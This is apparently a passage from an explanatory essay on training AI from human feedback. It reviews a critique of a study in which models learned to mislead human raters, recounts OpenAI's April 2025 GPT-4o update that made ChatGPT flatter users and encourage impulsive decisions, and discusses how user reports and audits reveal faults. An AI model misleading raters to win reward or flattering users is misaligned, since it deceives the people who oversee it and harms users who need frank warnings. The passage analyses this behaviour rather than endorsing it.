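Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later cast doubt on the cause of these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models received none of the passage text. The language model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't detect correct answers, which left persuasiveness as the main thing to reward. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

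Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reward models with full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original training it had stayed near 50%. When they restored the original's two faults, short passages and a reward model that couldn't see them, accuracy remained close to chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell didn't return. This fits poorly with their claim that the two faults were entirely responsible for that pattern, because the newer model or the reasoning must have made a difference too.

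Wen's team argues, in a reply published with the critique, that many developers outside the largest companies also have to shorten texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check a long source. The first point may be true, but their 2024 paper presents the set-up as ordinary training and mentions neither restriction.

Nobody has repeated the part of the experiment with human raters. The raters accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, so the experiment is good evidence that people under time pressure can reward convincing mistakes, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such mistakes. Chandna and colleagues accept that the danger is real, and say that it has already appeared in products trained on feedback from users rather than hired raters.

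### When approval rewards flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot flatter people, confirm their doubts and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, staff had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

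OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's training already combined several rewards, for qualities such as correctness and safety, and their weights affect which answer scores highest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the existing rewards and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs-ups count for 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If they count for 40%, the flattering one scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, even though nobody has asked for flattery.

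OpenAI believes that something like this happened but hasn't shown it. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI gave what it called an early assessment of the cause in a longer account. It said that several changes, including new uses of memory and fresher data, may each have contributed, and that together they had probably weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. It also said that the thumbs data had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account describes training the same model without the new reward, which would have shown how much the ratings mattered.

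The records of the launch are firmer evidence. Before the release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. So user approval was part of the decision to release the model as well as part of its training.

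A user who clicks thumbs-up may only mean that she liked an answer. She has no way of knowing that her click might make the chatbot more agreeable to someone else who needs to be warned about a dangerous plan. Users who dislike being flattered can tell the chatbot to stop, but that changes only their own conversations.

### Reporting faults for others to repair

User feedback also helped reveal the problem, since it was among the signals OpenAI's staff watched that weekend. Users only had to notice that something was wrong and say so, while the staff worked out what to do and changed the model.

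This division of work suits people like the screeners, who had no time to correct a model. A developer could check past cases with missing dates of birth to see whether the clue holds, which the screener who questioned it couldn't do. In response to screeners' remarks, Zytek and colleagues cut the displayed list from more than 400 facts to ten, with the rest available on request, and combined overlapping facts, such as a child's age in years and a separate entry for each age group. These changes made the explanations easier to read but did not affect the model's predictions.

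Reports are also more useful when somebody pools them. One YouTube user can't tell whether a button has cut her unwanted recommendations by 12% or not at all, but Mozilla could, because it had thousands of users and a control group. Its volunteers only had to reject videos and share their data. They didn't need a theory of how YouTube's model worked, and Mozilla didn't have one either. An audit like this can show that a control works badly without showing why. It also can't make the company change anything, and YouTube disputed the findings.

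Developers may also misjudge which reports matter. OpenAI's testers correctly suspected a problem but couldn't quantify it, and the company relied instead on figures from users who had tried the model only briefly. OpenAI has since promised to let such unquantified judgements block a release, even when the figures look good.
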